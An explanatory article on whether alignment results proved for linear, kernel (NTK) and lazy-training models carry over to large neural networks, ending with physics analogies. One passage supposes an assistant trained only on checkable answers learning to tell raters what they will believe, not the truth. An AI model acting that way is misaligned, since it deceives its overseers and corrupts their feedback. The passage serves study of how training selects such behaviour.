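# How Far Alignment Theory Built on Linear and Kernel Models Carries Over to Large Networks

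## What it means to replace a network by a linear model

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. The systems that matter are neural networks, which can have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers or more, and nobody can solve the equations that describe their training. Theorists in the field therefore prove results about smaller, more regular models, usually ones that are linear in some respect, and then argue that a large network behaves the same way. Whether it does depends on what the simplification leaves out.

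### What training settles and what it leaves open

A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$ that passes an input $x$, such as a passage of text turned into numbers, through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The numbers computed between input and output are the network's activations, or its internal representation of $x$.

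Training means choosing the weights. A loss $L(\theta)$ measures how far the outputs fall from the desired ones on a set of examples; squared loss, the easiest to handle, adds up the squared errors. Gradient descent finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest and takes a small step the other way,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Then it does so again, many thousands of times, usually on a small random batch of examples at each step. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, contrast this with classical methods such as linear regression, where the loss is a bowl and descent leads to the bottom. A deep network's loss surface has plateaus, saddle points and a great many minima, so the place where training ends depends on where it began and which way it went.

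Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Most safety training happens during fine-tuning, when the developer shows the model good answers or rewards the answers that human raters prefer.

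An alignment argument is meant to predict how the finished model will behave where nobody tested it, which the training data do not determine. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) starts from the observation that two networks can perform equally well on the training set while computing their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. Suppose that raters reward an assistant for true answers, but only on questions whose answers they can check. A network that tells the truth and a network that tells raters what they will believe could earn the same reward. Predicting which of them training will produce requires a theory of how training selects among solutions that fit equally well.

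When a linear regression has more parameters than examples, infinitely many parameter settings fit the data exactly, and gradient descent started from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters. One can then calculate its prediction for any new input by hand. This makes linear models attractive for alignment theory, and it explains why Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite results on deep linear networks and kernel regression to support their argument that data affect the trained network in predictable ways.

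### Linear in the data, or linear in the weights

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes those two lines of work as linearization in the data and linearization in the parameters. When people speak loosely of "the linear model of a network", they may mean either.

A **deep linear network** is what remains after one deletes the nonlinear functions between the layers:

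$$f(x) = W_L W_{L-1}\cdots W_1\,x.$$

In a deep linear network, doubling the input doubles the output. Since a product of matrices is another matrix, the layers together can compute nothing that a single layer could not, and the network will perform poorly on complex real problems, as Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli point out in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). But the output depends on products of weights, so the loss is not convex in the weights, and each layer's learning affects the others'. Simon and colleagues list the features of training that these networks share with ordinary deep networks: saddle points, long waits followed by abrupt improvement, oscillation at large learning rates, and a strong dependence on the starting weights.

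A **linearized model** keeps the nonlinear functions and simplifies the dependence on the weights. Fix a starting point $\theta_0$ and replace the network by its first-order Taylor expansion there:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The linear model is linear in $\theta$ but can be as nonlinear in $x$ as the original network. Training it is therefore linear regression, with the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ as a long list of fixed features of the input. The model can fit complicated functions, and theorists can calculate how it will generalize and how the architecture biases it towards some functions over others. It also reproduces double descent (test error that falls, rises, and falls again as the model grows) and the smooth scaling laws that relate error to the amount of data. However, its loss surface has none of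 the original network's saddle points, and for squared loss it is bowl-shaped.

A network with two weights shows the difference. Let $f(x) = b\,a\,x$. This is a deep linear network: linear in $x$, but quadratic in the weights, because they multiply each other. Its linearized model around $(a_0,b_0)$ is

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = \big[a_0b_0 + b_0(a-a_0) + a_0(b-b_0)\big]\,x,$$

which leaves out the term $(a-a_0)(b-b_0)\,x$. If both weights move a little, that term is a small number times a small number. If they move a lot, it can be most of the answer.

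### From a gradient step to a kernel

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) lets one follow the training of a linearized model without tracking its weights. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced it, and *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) derives it in three lines. The argument below follows the same derivation, but uses squared loss from the start.

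Take examples $(x_i,y_i)$, the loss $L = \tfrac12\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, and steps so small that training is a continuous motion in time $t$, with time measured so that the learning rate drops out. The weights move as

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

Now ask what this does to the output at some other input $x$. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate $\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot d\theta/dt$, and substituting gives

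$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

$K$ is the NTK, which measures how much a training step on one input, $x'$, changes the output at another, $x$. A large positive value means that correcting the output at $x'$ pushes the output at $x$ in the same direction, and a value of zero means that the step has no immediate effect on the output at $x$. The equation is exact for any differentiable network at each instant of this idealized training, with the kernel computed from the weights at that instant (the empirical NTK).

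The trouble is that the gradients depend on the weights, so $K$ changes as training goes on; the amount by which it changes is the kernel drift. A linearized model has none, because its gradients are those at $\theta_0$ for good. With $K$ fixed the equation is linear, and one can solve it. Write $X$ for the training inputs, $y$ for their targets, $f_0$ for the function at the start, and $K(X,X)$ for the table of kernel values between every pair of training inputs. The errors on the training set shrink as $e^{-K(X,X)t}$, and if that table has an inverse, training ends at

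$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,\big(y-f_0(X)\big).$$

This is kernel regression, a statistical method much older than the NTK. It fits every training example exactly. At a new input, it corrects the initial prediction by a weighted sum of the initial training errors, with weights computed from the kernel. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) uses the common variant that adds a small constant to the diagonal of $K(X,X)$, which gives up an exact fit for stability. A statistician ordinarily chooses the kernel, but here the network's architecture and starting weights determine it.

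For the two-weight network, the kernel at the input $x=1$ is $a^2+b^2$. Suppose the target output is 1 and training starts with $a$ and $b$ equal and their product at 0.001. The kernel then grows a thousandfold during training, from 0.002 to nearly 2. The true network gets halfway to its target after about 3.5 units of time, and its output barely changes for most of that period. The linearized model, which keeps the initial kernel, takes about 346 units, and its output changes fastest at the start, when the true network's is barely changing. Both end at the same output. If training instead starts from $a=b=10$ with a target of 101, the weights need to change by only half a percent and the kernel by one percent, so the linearized model describes training very well. The two cases differ only in the size of the starting weights relative to the distance they have to travel.

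### Features that move and features that stay put

The usual criticism of the linearized model is that it cannot do **feature learning**, a change in the network's internal representations during training. Researchers dispute the fuller definition, but Simon and colleagues find agreement that, at a minimum, the hidden activations on a given input have to change from their starting values. This often causes confusion because the hidden weights in a linearized model do change, but the output depends on them only through gradients computed once, at $\theta_0$. If those gradients do not separate the cases that matter, the model cannot learn better ones and can only compensate with more data. Accordingly, Simon and colleagues report that such models often overestimate how many examples a network needs.

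Deep linear networks pass the minimum test, since their hidden activations do change. But *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) notes that networks that can express only linear functions allow only weak forms of feature learning. So neither simplification lets a network construct new nonlinear features suited to its task, which many people regard as central to deep learning.

Alignment theory also often uses an even simpler model, the **random feature model**, in which the hidden layers keep their random initial values and training changes only the last layer. Jacot and colleagues introduce the NTK by first considering a similar model, a sum of $P$ random functions in which training changes only the coefficients. This model is exactly linear in its coefficients, so its kernel, an average of products of the random functions, stays constant during training at any size. They then show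 that the kernel of a full network does vary during training and becomes constant only in a particular infinite-width limit.

The starting point $\theta_0$ need not be random. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) analyses a model that learns features on one task, then freezes the resulting kernel and uses it as a fixed feature map for a second task. This is important for alignment, where the expansion point of interest is usually a pretrained language model. A linearized model around pretrained weights already includes what the network learned in pretraining. It assumes only that the network learns no new features during fine-tuning, which is a much weaker assumption than that it learns none from the start.

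Models with fixed features can also learn in context. In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and many researchers have explained it by special circuits that form during training. Turnbull and Simon tested kernel regression on a simplified version of the problem. Each input contained several pairs of points and values generated by a hidden linear rule, plus one point whose value the model had to supply. The training rules came from a small pool, 16 in one experiment. As the number of training examples grew, the error on rules from outside the pool fell close to that of the best possible method, then rose again as the model memorized the pool. The features stayed fixed throughout, so the result is a counterexample to the claim that in-context learning requires feature learning. Turnbull and Simon add that learned features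 would make the process more efficient. Inferring a linear rule is also very different from inferring what a user wants.

### How a result can carry over

That counterexample is a case of **existence transfer**, the least demanding way for a toy result to bear on real networks. The simplified model shows that something can happen, but not how often or how strongly. **Qualitative transfer** requires the mechanism found in the simplified model to operate in the large network too, so that interfering with it has the expected effect. Turnbull and Simon also have some evidence of this kind. Their kernel theory attributes memorization to the finer statistics of the pool of training rules, and when they removed those statistics while keeping the number of rules the same, transformers (the architecture behind current language models) took substantially longer to memorize. **Quantitative transfer**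 requires the simplified model's numerical predictions to hold as well. They hold for the two-weight network started at 10, but are off by a factor of a hundred for the same network started near zero.

How much of a result about linear models must carry over to real networks depends on the claim it is used to support. Little must carry over to show that a failure is possible. If gradient descent on blameless data produces bad behaviour in a linearized model, then any general argument that blameless data guarantee good behaviour is wrong. This applies to real networks too, because suitable scaling pushes any architecture into the regime where its linearized model is accurate. However, the result doesn't show how likely the failure is. Kernel models need more data than networks that learn features, and a failure caused by this need for more data may disappear once the features can adapt.

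A safety guarantee is in a weaker position because it has to hold in the deployed system. Suppose the small network has a second input, so that $f(x) = b\,(a_1x_1 + a_2x_2)$, and starts from $b=1$, $a_1=0$, $a_2=1$. The input $(0,1)$ represents a behaviour worth protecting, where the output is 1, and $(1,0)$ represents an unrelated task, where the output is 0. The kernel between the two inputs is $a_1a_2$, which is initially zero, so in the linearized model, provably no amount of training on the task can change the protected behaviour. But if we train the actual network until its output on the task is 2, $a_1$ grows, the kernel becomes nonzero, and the shared weight $b$ begins to change. By the end of training, this has raised the protected output from 1 to about 1.6.

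The theorem remained correct, but its assumption no longer held. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the general point with a milder case, in which a theorem about training where the weights barely move may explain why a wide network converges without explaining feature learning. The bad outcome does not necessarily occur when a guarantee lapses, and small violations can be harmless. If the task had required an output of only 0.1, the protected output would have shifted by half a percent. A guarantee of this sort is therefore about as useful as the available bound on kernel drift.

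### Alignment claims that rest on these models

Eight claims about alignment lean on one or another of these simplifications. They differ in what they linearize and around which weights.

| Claim | Simplified model behind it |
|---|---|
| Networks learn skills in a predictable order, strongest patterns in the data first | Deep linear network |
| Theory can predict which of the many solutions that fit the data training will find | Kernel regression, or the closely related Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) |
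| Fine-tuning a language model is close to a linear problem | Linearized model around the pretrained weights |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated data leaves safety training intact | Linearized model with a kernel near zero between the two kinds of input |
| A student model picks up its teacher's traits even from data that seem to have nothing to do with them (subliminal learning) | First-order expansion around shared starting weights, for one small gradient step |
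| A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model | Random feature model, or a trained last layer on fixed features |
| Influence functions can trace a behaviour to the training examples behind it | Linearized model around the trained weights, with a quadratic approximation to the loss |
| Theory can forecast what reinforcement learning on a learned reward will do to a model | Reward that is linear in fixed features |

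## When a wide network behaves like a kernel method and when it learns features

Most of these claims hold only if the kernel stays near its starting value throughout training. Large size alone does not ensure this, although in 2018 it seemed that it might. The outcome depends on how the output and the learning rate scale as the network grows, and a designer can choose scalings that lead either way.

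### The infinite-width theorem

Jacot and colleagues proved that the NTK stays constant during training in the limit where a fully connected network's width (the number of neurons in each hidden layer) goes to infinity. In this limit, the starting kernel also no longer depends on which random weights were drawn. The theorem covers any fixed length of training time and assumes a smooth nonlinearity. It also assumes that each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of the number of terms, which turned out to be the assumption that mattered.

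A network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons and a single number as input is enough to see why:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,\phi(u_i x).$$

Here $\phi$ is the nonlinearity, and the weights start as random numbers whose size does not depend on $n$. The terms have random signs and largely cancel, so the sum is about $\sqrt n$ in size and the output is about 1 in size. A gradient step changes $u_i$ in proportion to $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}v_i\,\phi'(u_i x)\,x$, which shrinks as $n$ grows, so each neuron's activation hardly changes in a wide network.

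The output can still reach its target while every hidden activation stays close to its initial value. When $u_i$ changes, neuron $i$'s contribution to the output changes by $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}v_i\,\phi'(u_i x)\,x$ times that change. The change in $u_i$ is itself proportional to $v_i$, so the product contains $v_i^2$ rather than $v_i$, and the changes in the neurons' contributions all have the same sign. Each is of size $1/n$ and there are $n$ of them, so their sum does not shrink as the network gets wider.

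Jacot and colleagues measured how much the kernel changes during training in four-layer networks. After 200 steps, the kernel had visibly grown in a network 500 neurons wide but had barely changed in one 10,000 neurons wide. Narrower networks also converged faster than wide ones. They suggested that the kernel's growth was the cause, because multiplying the kernel by some factor has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that factor.

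### Laziness comes from the scale of the output

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) shows that almost any smooth model of any size can be made to behave like a kernel method, so width is not really the cause. The paper uses the term **lazy training** for cases where a model and its linearized version follow nearly the same path until training stops. To produce lazy training, one sets the model's output to zero at the start and multiplies the output by a large constant $\alpha$. A tiny movement of the weights is then enough to reach the target, and the gradients barely change over so short a distance.

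A variant of the earlier two-weight network, $f=\alpha(uv-1)$, shows the effect. Training starts from $u=v=1$, where the output is 0, and the target is 1. The linearized model, $\alpha[(u-1)+(v-1)]$, reaches the target when each weight has moved by $1/(2\alpha)$. The real network reaches it when $uv=1+1/\alpha$, by which point its kernel, $\alpha^2(u^2+v^2)$, has grown by a factor of $1+1/\alpha$.

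| | $\alpha=100$ | $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in each weight, linearized model | 0.005 | 5 |
| Change in each weight, real network | 0.00499 | 2.32 |
| Growth of the kernel | 1% | 11-fold |

The linear theory is accurate to within a fraction of a percent at $\alpha=100$, but it overstates the weight change by a factor of two at $\alpha=0.1$. The network has two weights in both cases, so the difference is not due to width.

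Chizat and colleagues derive a number that one can compute before training starts. For squared loss it is

$$\kappa = |f_0-y|\;\frac{\lVert\nabla^2 f\rVert}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2},$$

the distance the output has to travel, multiplied by the size of the second derivatives and divided by the squared size of the gradient. If $\kappa$ is much smaller than 1, the loss can fall a long way before the gradients change noticeably, and training is lazy. In the example $\kappa=1/(2\alpha)$, which is 0.005 in one case and 5 in the other. A large $\kappa$ proves nothing, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

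The infinite-width theorem looks like a special case. For a sum of $n$ neurons with a prefactor $\alpha(n)$ and random starting weights, $\kappa$ is at most of order $n^{-1/2}+1/(n\,\alpha(n))$. If the prefactor is $1/\sqrt n$, both terms vanish as the network widens, so the network becomes lazy, but the second term stays constant if the prefactor is $1/n$.

Simon and colleagues reran one of the paper's demonstrations, training a network of 200 neurons to imitate a fixed network of three. With the output multiplied by 0.1, the neurons grew and turned until they clustered along the fixed network's three directions. This kind of training is now usually called rich. With the output multiplied by 30, the neurons hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

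### Dividing by the width instead

Suppose the output is $\tfrac1n\sum_i v_i\,\phi(u_i x)$, an average over $n$ neurons. For this average to change by order 1, a typical neuron's contribution must change by order 1, or a few must change enormously. If each contribution shifts by only $1/\sqrt n$, the average shifts by at most $1/\sqrt n$, even when all the shifts are in the same direction. The network's features therefore have to move if it is to learn anything. Because the gradient for each neuron is of order $1/n$, this requires a learning rate that grows in proportion to $n$. At the start of training, the output is close to zero because the random terms mostly cancel in the average.

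The theory of this limit, called the **mean-field limit**, is about as old as the NTK. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) treated the neurons like particles of a gas. The network's output depends only on how the neurons are distributed over the space of possible weights, so one can track their density instead of each neuron. The density obeys a partial differential equation, which the paper tested on the problem of distinguishing two clouds of points with the same centre and different spreads. With 800 neurons and 40-dimensional inputs, the lengths of the weight vectors during training followed the equation's solution closely.

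The number of neurons does not appear in that equation. Once a network has many more neurons than each neuron has weights, adding more neurons changes its behavior very little, but its features still change during training. The equation is nonlinear and much harder to solve than kernel regression. Training can also still get stuck, because although the error is a convex function of the density, neurons have to move continuously and cannot jump to where they would be useful. A year later, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, recovered kernel ridge regression (the variant with a small constant on the diagonal) as a special limit of the mean-field analysis, so the kernel and mean-field descriptions are less opposed than they first appear.

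Those results concern one hidden layer. Yang and Hu (2020) studied deeper networks in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. They considered every scheme in which the multipliers, the starting weights and the learning rate scale as powers of the width. Some schemes diverge as the network widens, and others leave the function unchanged by training. They proved that each remaining scheme has an infinite-width limit in which either the last hidden layer's activations change during training or the network follows a fixed kernel, but not both.

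| Scheme | Starting size of the output weights | Learning rate | Infinite-width limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (the default in the PyTorch library) | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/n$ | Kernel |
| NTK | $1/\sqrt n$ | constant | Kernel |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | $1/n$ | $n$ | Features change |
| Maximal update | $1/n$ | constant | Features change |

The learning rates in different rows can't be compared, because the schemes also place their multipliers differently. The last row is Yang and Hu's proposal, the **maximal update parameterization** (μP), which lets every layer change as much as it can without the activations or outputs growing without bound. With one hidden layer, it reduces to the mean-field scheme.

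The theorem requires the nonlinearity to be tanh or a smoothed version of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the number of training steps to stay fixed as the width grows. Without the condition on the nonlinearity, the theorem can fail. If one trains only the first layer of a linear network with one hidden layer, the hidden activations move while the kernel stays constant, so the network is in both categories. The result also describes a limit, so it implies only that widening a network with PyTorch's default settings, while lowering the learning rate to keep it stable, will eventually make it lazy. Yang and Hu say explicitly that such networks can learn features at ordinary widths.

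A wide network can either behave like a kernel method or learn features, so the width of large systems does not by itself justify applying linearized models to them. In Yang and Hu's experiments on word embeddings, networks of finite width came closer to the feature-learning limit as they widened, while embeddings from the NTK limit were essentially random.

### Networks against their own kernels

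The same architecture can be trained in both regimes to see what is lost in the lazy one. Chizat and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with widened versions of two standard image networks. They made each network lazy by multiplying its output by ten million.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
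| VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Slow optimization accounts for part of the 28- and 34-point gaps, which makes them weaker evidence against the kernel account than they appear. The linearized models had far more parameters than examples and should have been able to fit the training set exactly, but the training column shows that they didn't. The linear problem was so badly conditioned that gradient descent learned some directions much more slowly than others and never finished. The paper also cites a linearized network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%, and a linear method on random features that reached 84.2%, less than six points below the ordinary VGG-11. On this task, fixed features in themselves lowered accuracy much less than these networks' own initial gradients did.

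Architecture matters too. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) summarizes a broad comparison by Lee and colleagues (2020), in which infinite-width kernels often did better than finite networks but usually did worse than conventional convolutional networks.

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained networks and their NTKs on training sets of increasing size. On CIFAR-10, the errors of a wide residual network and its kernel fell in a similar way up to about 10,000 images. On two families of artificial targets, the errors diverged at about 1,000 examples, after which the network's error was lower by orders of magnitude. In one family, the output depended on only a few directions in the input space. The other consisted of staircase functions, such as $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$,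 where each term multiplies the previous one by a new variable, so learning the easy terms helps to find the hard ones. Whether a kernel approximates a network well therefore depends on the task and the amount of data, and an experiment with only a few hundred examples may show no difference.

### How many examples a fixed kernel needs

A counting argument explains why the gap can become so large. Let the inputs be points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and let the target be a single-index target, which depends on only one hidden direction $w$, so that $y=g(w\cdot x)$. Let $g$ be a polynomial of degree $k$, chosen so that lower-degree polynomials capture none of it.

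Kernel regression that starts from a zero output and is trained on $m$ examples returns a weighted sum of $m$ functions, $K(\cdot,x_1),\dots,K(\cdot,x_m)$. These functions do not depend on $w$, because the kernel is fixed without using the labels. But as $w$ varies over the sphere, the possible targets spread evenly over a space of roughly $d^k/k!$ dimensions. Averaged over $w$, a combination of $m$ fixed functions can therefore capture at most a fraction $m/(d^k/k!)$ of the target's variance. With $d=100$ and $k=3$, the space has about 170,000 dimensions, so with 10,000 examples the kernel can explain at most about 6% of a typical target's variance. To explain most of it, the kernel needs on the order of $d^k$ examples.

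A network that can change its features has much less to learn, only the 100 numbers in $w$ and a curve in one variable. The number of examples gradient descent needs depends on the target, and some directions are much harder to find than others. Göring and colleagues collect many families of targets for which the number of examples needed grows polynomially or even exponentially for kernels, but only linearly or as a lower-degree polynomial for networks.

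The argument applies to any kernel fixed in advance, whatever architecture it comes from, but it holds only on average over hidden directions, so it does not cover a kernel that happens to favour the right direction. A kernel taken from a pretrained model may well do so, which is one reason to judge fine-tuning separately.

### The case for kernels

St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that the word "lazy" understates what the NTK does, because small movements of many neurons add up. In a network with two hidden layers trained on text, the last hidden layer's activations moved a total distance of 4.9 from their starting values at a width of 10,000, and 10.6 at a width of 30,000. The largest movement of any single neuron was about 0.1 in both cases. They also prove that the inner product between two inputs' hidden activations changes during training even at infinite width.

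This conflicts with Yang and Hu less than it seems to. Yang and Hu divide that inner product by the width before taking the limit, and St-Arnaud and colleagues do not. The undivided inner product is proportional to the width, so a change in it can persist while becoming a negligible fraction of the total. In the lazy regime, the hidden activations change in just the pattern that the existing output weights pick up, which is how the output changes. A new output layer trained on the same activations for another purpose would be almost unaffected by this change. People who say that lazy networks learn no features are right if they mean, as they usually do, that the hidden layers learn nothing reusable.

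The measurements are hard to interpret. If individual movements shrink with width, the largest one should have fallen between 10,000 and 30,000 neurons, but it rose from 0.096 to 0.138. Two widths are too few to say why. The paper's criticism of the word-embedding experiment is stronger. Yang and Hu used a network with one hidden layer, no nonlinearity, and a separate input for each word, so the starting embeddings of different words were unrelated by construction. A kernel that cannot improve on those embeddings was bound to do badly. This weakens the experiment as evidence about kernels in general, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which covers deep nonlinear networks.

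As an infinitely wide network gets deeper, its kernel stops distinguishing between new inputs, and the predictions stop depending on the data. St-Arnaud and colleagues show that the predictions remain sensible if depth grows slowly enough relative to the size of the dataset and training stops at a suitable time. The width must still be much larger than the depth. Earlier work they cite found that when depth is large relative to width, the kernel varies widely from one random initialization to the next, so a single limiting kernel no longer describes the network.

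Göring and colleagues raise a different objection, that feature learning does not by itself show that a network will generalize. They measured how far the NTK moved in networks trained on correct labels and in networks trained on shuffled ones, where there is nothing to generalize. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the NTK moved about as far in both cases. For staircase functions, the distances differed once there were about 3,000 examples. But when they multiplied the network's output by 100, that difference disappeared and the error on new inputs hardly changed. By Chizat and colleagues' argument, a large enough multiplier would reduce the network to its kernel's performance, so 100 was presumably not large enough. Other common measures, based on the last hidden layer, did no better at separating real learning from memorization. Conversely, a network whose initial kernel already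 suits the task can generalize well even if its NTK hardly moves.

A network's kernel can change during training without the network learning anything useful, and a network can perform well even if its kernel stays fixed. For many alignment claims, it matters little whether the change is useful, because a guarantee that assumes a fixed kernel no longer applies once the kernel changes, whether or not test performance improves.

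### Checking a particular network

Researchers can test whether a given training run is lazy without settling the general debate. Several tests are available, and they detect different things.

The most direct measure is kernel drift, which compares the empirical NTK on a fixed set of inputs before and after training. Göring and colleagues use one minus the centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that equals 1 when the two kernel matrices agree up to an overall factor. Ignoring that factor is reasonable for claims about final predictions, because uniform growth in the kernel speeds up training but cancels out of the kernel regression formula. It is a poor choice for claims about how long something takes to learn, because the measure could miss an 11-fold increase like the one in the two-weight example. The choice of inputs also matters. Testing whether training on a task disturbs a protected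 behaviour requires the kernel values between the task's inputs and the protected inputs, and an average over the training set can hide them.

Some drift is normal. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, followed the kernel's alignment with the training labels,

$$\frac{y^{\top}K\,y}{\lVert y\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $K$. A high value means that the kernel learns the pattern in the labels quickly compared with other patterns. In fully connected networks and small vision transformers, higher learning rates produced kernels that ended up better aligned, even when training stopped at about the same loss.

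They connect this to a known effect of large steps. With squared loss, the kernel's largest eigenvalue (suitably normalized) tends to rise during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then hovers there. Alignment improved fastest when this eigenvalue fell back. A linearized model could not behave this way, because its eigenvalues are constant. Gradient descent on it either converges or, if the largest eigenvalue exceeds $2/\eta$, diverges. Whether a network stays lazy therefore also depends on the learning rate, which theorems about infinitely small steps leave out.

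A second test is to train the linearized model alongside the real one, from the same starting weights and on the same batches. Software can compute the linearized model's output at each step as a single directional derivative, without storing a gradient for every example. If the network behaves like a kernel method, the two models should agree on new inputs, which matching training losses alone can't show. Göring and colleagues define the feature learning gap as the kernel's test error minus the network's, which directly measures how much feature learning reduces test error. The CIFAR-10 results suggest checking that the linearized model has fitted the training data, because otherwise the gap also includes its failure to converge.

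The third test varies the output scale. Chizat and colleagues subtracted the initial output from VGG-11, multiplied the result by $\alpha$, and divided the loss by $\alpha^2$ to keep the training speed comparable. They repeated the run for values of $\alpha$ from 1 to ten million. As $\alpha$ increased, accuracy dropped and then levelled off. The plateau is the lazy regime, and the size of the drop shows how far ordinary training was from it. They also recorded the share of neurons that were active on the same inputs before and after training. This share approaches 100% as a network becomes lazy, and it takes very little compute to measure.

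This last experiment is especially suited to alignment claims, because one can plot any behaviour against $\alpha$ in place of accuracy. For example, if a model gives dishonest answers at the same rate at $\alpha=1$ as on the plateau, a linearized model may be good enough to predict that behaviour, even if it badly underestimates the network's accuracy.

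## What physics teaches about trusting a linear approximation

Physicists have relied on linear approximations and similar simplifications for centuries, and their experience shows what makes one trustworthy for predicting a particular quantity.

### The pendulum

A pendulum of length $L$, at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, obeys

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = -\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For small angles in radians, $\sin\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$. Writing $\theta$ in its place makes the equation linear, and every solution then has the same period, $T_0 = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, however wide the swing. The true period grows with the largest angle reached, $\theta_0$. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, quote the correction that Bernoulli found in 1749:

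$$T \approx T_0\left(1+\frac{\theta_0^2}{16}\right).$$

| Largest angle | Excess of the true period over $T_0$ | Excess by Bernoulli's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 45° | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| 90° | 18% | 15% |
| 170° | 144% | 55% |

The linear formula for a pendulum's period, $T_0$, is accurate to 0.1% only up to an amplitude of 7°, while Bernoulli's formula, which adds a correction term, is that accurate up to 41°. The correction term also lets us estimate the linear formula's error without solving the full equation. At 170° the estimate is poor, but it is large enough to show that $T_0$ is unreliable.

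Small errors can add up. At an amplitude of 45°, the linear approximation's period is off by only 4%, but *Finding the period of a simple pendulum* (2018) points out that after about 13 swings the linear pendulum is half a period out of step with the real one. Whether this matters depends on what the approximation is used to predict. For the two-weight network started near zero, the linearized model's training time was off by a factor of a hundred, but its final output was right.

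The linear model also leaves out full rotation. If the pendulum hangs from a rigid rod, an angular speed of $2\sqrt{g/L}$ at the bottom is just enough to carry it to the top. In the linear model, it turns back at 2 radians, or about 115°. At higher speeds, the real pendulum goes round in full circles, while the linear one still swings back and forth, only wider. Adding more terms to Bernoulli's formula doesn't help, because the formula only gives the period of a back-and-forth swing.

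### Mean-field theory of a magnet

The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of spins that each point up ($+1$) or down ($-1$). Each pair of neighbouring spins has energy $-J$ if they point the same way and $+J$ if they point opposite ways. Most spins line up at low temperatures, so the grid is magnetized, but the magnetization vanishes above a critical temperature.

Mean-field theory simplifies the problem by replacing each spin's neighbours with the average spin, $m$. If every spin has $z$ neighbours, and the temperature $T$ is in units of energy, the average has to satisfy

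$$m = \tanh\!\left(\frac{zJm}{T}\right).$$

A nonzero solution exists only if the right-hand side rises more steeply than the left at $m=0$, which requires $T<zJ$. The predicted critical temperature is therefore $T_c=zJ$, or $4J$ on a square grid. Onsager's exact solution for that grid gives $2J/\ln(1+\sqrt2)$, about $2.27J$.

In one dimension the theory predicts a transition at a temperature of $2J$, but none occurs. Reversing every spin to the right of some point in a chain raises the energy by only $2J$. A chain of $N$ spins has about $N$ such points, so the reversal adds about $\ln N$ to the entropy. In a long enough chain, $T\ln N$ exceeds $2J$ at any temperature above zero, so the order breaks up.

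Just below $T_c$, expanding the tanh to third order gives $m^2\approx 3(T_c-T)/T_c$. The magnetization $m$ should therefore vanish as $(T_c-T)^{1/2}$ when the temperature $T$ rises to $T_c$, in any number of dimensions.

| Dimensions | $T_c$, mean-field | $T_c$, actual | Exponent, mean-field | Exponent, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2J$ | no transition | 1/2 | no transition |
| 2 | $4J$ | $2.27J$ | 1/2 | 1/8 |
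| 3 | $6J$ | $4.51J$ | 1/2 | about 0.33 |
| 4 | $8J$ | $6.68J$ | 1/2 | 1/2, with a logarithmic correction |
| 5 | $10J$ | $8.78J$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In five dimensions the approximation gives exactly the right exponent but a critical temperature that is still 14% too high, so it can be right about one quantity and wrong about another in the same system.

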